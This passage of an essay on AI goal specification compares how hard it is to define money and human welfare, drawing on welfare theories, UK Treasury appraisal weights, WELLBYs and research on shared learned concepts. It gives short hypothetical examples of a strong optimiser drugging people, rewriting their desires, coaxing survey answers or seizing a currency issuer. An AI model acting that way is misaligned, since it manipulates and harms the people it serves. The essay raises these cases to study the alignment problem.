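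These theories disagree about the woman who gives 50 dollars to a charity that never digs its wells. If she dies without finding out, a hedonist will say she lost nothing, because she enjoyed believing in the wells. Many desire theorists will say she didn't get what she wanted, though some deny that a wish about strangers affects how well her own life goes. An objective list theorist may say she lacked an achievement she thought she had.

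Theories of welfare also differ about more ordinary lives, such as that of a parent who is more tired and less cheerful than before but wouldn't go back. Theories of money differ less in practice, because philosophers who disagree about whether a bank balance is an object will still agree on how much is in the account.

A strong optimiser could satisfy any of these theories in ways that most people would reject. If its goal were pleasure, it could keep everyone on a drug. Robert Nozick made a similar point against hedonism in 1974. He imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like, and expected many to refuse to enter it for life. If the goal were satisfied desires, the AI could change people so that they wanted only things that are easy to provide. If the goal were an objective list of goods, the AI could neglect anything left off the list by mistake.

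Specifying everything people value may be harder than specifying their welfare, because they also value things that don't benefit them, such as clean water for strangers. In the thread under Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter argued that specifying morality wouldn't be enough either, because people would want a superintelligence not to make life boring for everyone forever, even if avoiding boredom isn't a moral duty. So the fourth step of the argument, if anything, understates the difficulty. If the earlier steps were right, money would be even harder to specify than welfare, which is a good reason to doubt that those steps apply to money in general.

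### Putting a price on welfare

Economists often measure a person's gain from something by the most they could pay for it without ending up worse off. This converts welfare into dollars. If the conversion were reliable, an AI that could count dollars would be close to measuring welfare.

The conversion depends on how much money people already have. A common simple assumption is that someone with *w* dollars has a utility of ln *w*, the natural logarithm of *w*, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. For someone with 100 dollars, another 10 adds

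ln(110) − ln(100) = 0.095.

For someone with 10,000 dollars, it adds only

ln(10,010) − ln(10,000) = 0.001.

The same 10 dollars does about 95 times as much for the poorer person, although a bank would record two identical deposits.

Suppose a new park would add 0.05 to the utility of each of them. The poorer person could pay up to 100 × (1 − *e*^−0.05), or 4.88 dollars, and be no worse off than without the park. The richer person could pay 488 dollars. These amounts make the richer person's gain look a hundred times as large, although both gain the same utility. An AI that maximised the total of such amounts would build parks where rich people live.

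The British government tries to correct for this. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), a guide to judging public spending, analysts can multiply the gains of any group by a welfare weight:

(national median income / the group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. An extra 1,000 pounds counts as 2,462 pounds if it goes to households with half the median income, and as 406 pounds if it goes to those with twice the median.

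The exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) assumes 1.0, the value for logarithmic utility, when it compares present and future benefits, but it also cites research that puts the figure at 1.3 or 1.5. The choice of exponent can decide which of two schemes looks better.

| Exponent | Weighted value of £5,000 for a household with twice the median income | Weighted value of £1,000 for a household with half the median income |
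|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | £2,500 | £2,000 |
| 1.3 | £2,031 | £2,462 |
| 1.5 | £1,768 | £2,828 |

The value of a sum of money also depends on what it stands for. Under the Treasury's rules, a benefit of 1 million pounds in 30 years' time is worth about 356,000 pounds today if it is extra income, but about 640,000 pounds if it is better health. The values differ because people are likely to be richer by then, which makes extra income less valuable to them but doesn't make an extra year of life less valuable.

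Another method starts by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* explains that one WELLBY is a one-point change for one person for one year. The recommended value is 13,000 pounds in 2019 prices, with a range of 10,000 to 16,000. If a programme raises the satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for a year, it produces 200 WELLBYs, worth 2.6 million pounds at the recommended value.

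So officials do have a working measure of welfare, but to get one they had to take a position on what welfare is. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* states that "Wellbeing is about how people feel", which an objective list theorist would deny. The measure is also imprecise, since the top of the range is 60 per cent higher than the bottom. A bank could not keep its customers if it were this unsure of their balances. An AI with the goal of producing WELLBYs might find it easiest to persuade everyone to answer "10".

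HM Treasury doesn't let analysts rely on any single number. Analysts should not reject a scheme just because its costs exceed its measured benefits, since it may have large benefits that nobody can price. Human officials can follow that advice because they have some idea of what the number leaves out. An AI that maximises the number would need to learn what is missing from another source.

### Four kinds of difficulty

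"Hard to specify" can mean that people disagree about a concept, can't observe it, can't write it down, or can't protect their definition from a strong optimiser.

| Kind of difficulty | Money | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over the concept | Philosophers disagree about what money is, but banks, shops and courts agree on nearly every case | Theories disagree about ordinary lives as well as unusual ones |
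| Observability | Banks keep records, and anyone can offer a note to a shop and see whether it takes it | Nobody keeps an official record, so researchers rely on choices, behaviour and questionnaires |
| Length of definition | Laws and accounting standards are long, but people have written them, and courts and accountants fill the gaps | Surveys give a short substitute, but nobody has written a definition that most people accept |
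| Robustness under optimisation | An AI can alter records, move prices or take over the issuer | An AI can drug people, change their desires or influence their answers |

Money is much easier to agree on, observe and define than human welfare. The 2008 claim that money is as hard to specify seems wrong for everyday purposes, since people have been writing software for decades that handles money correctly. The claim is more plausible if the definition has to withstand a strong optimiser, because nobody has a definition of either money or welfare that would.

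Even then, some goals involving money are easier to protect than others. A designer who wants an AI to keep accurate accounts needs it to report what the bank's records contain without changing them. A money goal becomes nearly as hard to protect as welfare only when the AI has to produce wealth, has great freedom in how to do it, and must leave its owner glad of the result. The 2008 comment was about a machine with roughly this job, but it drew a conclusion about understanding dollars, which is a much easier task.

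### Would a capable system learn these concepts anyway?

Designers may not need to define money or welfare if AI systems learn these concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis, described in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, is that many kinds of mind will learn approximately the same high-level concepts as people. If money or welfare is such a concept, a designer could hope to find it inside a system and refer to it.

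John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) uses a gas as the standard example. Collisions between molecules magnify any uncertainty about their motion, and soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help predict what the gas will do. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to use these three quantities, because this limit comes from the gas, not the observer.

The theory is far from complete. Its main mathematical result concerns natural latents, the variables that satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions for guaranteed translation between minds. Wentworth thinks these may be the only rigorous starting point so far. He says the theory doesn't yet explain how to represent such variables or what laws connect them, and that researchers understand even less about how neural networks come to represent the structure of the world.

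Wentworth and Lorell also point out that natural latents don't always exist. Whether a currency works is nearly a natural latent, because visiting any one shop almost settles the question. How well someone's life is going seems much further from being one. Suppose a smile, a salary and a diary entry each indicate this correctly 70 per cent of the time. Someone who started with even odds, or one bit of uncertainty, would still have about 0.88 bits after seeing any one of them, so the theorem would not guarantee that a machine's concept of welfare matched ours.

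A reader of Wentworth's plan objected that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for people but less so for AIs, because they depend on the kind of mind one has. Welfare probably has this problem too, at least if it consists partly of feelings. But a system can predict whether shops will accept a banknote without feeling anything about money.

Researchers have also looked for shared concepts by comparing neural networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a common statistical model of reality as they grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measurements exaggerate this convergence. Bigger networks describe each item with more numbers and have more layers to compare, and both can raise the similarity score even when two networks have nothing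 in common. To measure the score expected by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one network's representation of a coin might be paired with another's representation of a horse.

After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Different networks still gave items more of the same close neighbours than chance would predict, but the distances to those neighbours were no more similar than chance would predict. (If each item has 10 neighbours among 1,001 items, the overlap expected by chance is 1 per cent.) Two networks might therefore both place coins and cheques nearest to a banknote, but place a gift card at different distances from it. This overlap would help more with ordinary cases of money than with borderline ones.

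*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that measures of local and overall similarity differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. Other researchers found that networks' agreement about which items are neighbours falls sharply in larger collections. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain this at least partly by noting that a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance in a larger collection. A banknote's ten nearest neighbours might be coins and cheques in a small collection, but ten photographs of the same note in a huge one, and two networks could easily rank those photographs differently.

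*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a similar internal structure doesn't show that two networks represent the same thing. For example, both might group banknotes together, one because shops accept them and the other because they are rectangular pieces of printed paper. The networks would give the same answers until a government withdrew one of the notes.

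*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, argues for the weaker claim that learners develop similar concepts when they face similar environments and pressures. It compares this to evolution, in which sharks and dolphins developed similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but squid, which have no backbone, developed a very different one. According to the essay, aliens would probably discover arithmetic by themselves, but would share our concepts of money, smiles and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data. Language models learn from human data, so on this view they should have a concept of money much like ours.

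Even so, shared concepts can be fragile. The essay describes image classifiers that label ordinary photographs of apples as people would, but label an apple a toaster with high confidence after someone adds carefully chosen noise that people barely notice. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, the classifiers responded much more like people. To make such a classifier mistake an elephant for a dinosaur, an attacker had to colour the elephant green and add spikes, which makes it look more like a dinosaur to people too.

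The essay's main concern is that an AI's concept of goodness might match ours in everyday cases but diverge once a powerful system starts optimising for it. A commenter who defended natural abstractions guessed that "good", as people understand it, isn't one. An AI's concept of money could diverge in the same way, but people would probably notice sooner. A baker who can't spend the AI's notes will refuse the next one, whereas people whose lives an AI has made worse may keep telling it they are satisfied.
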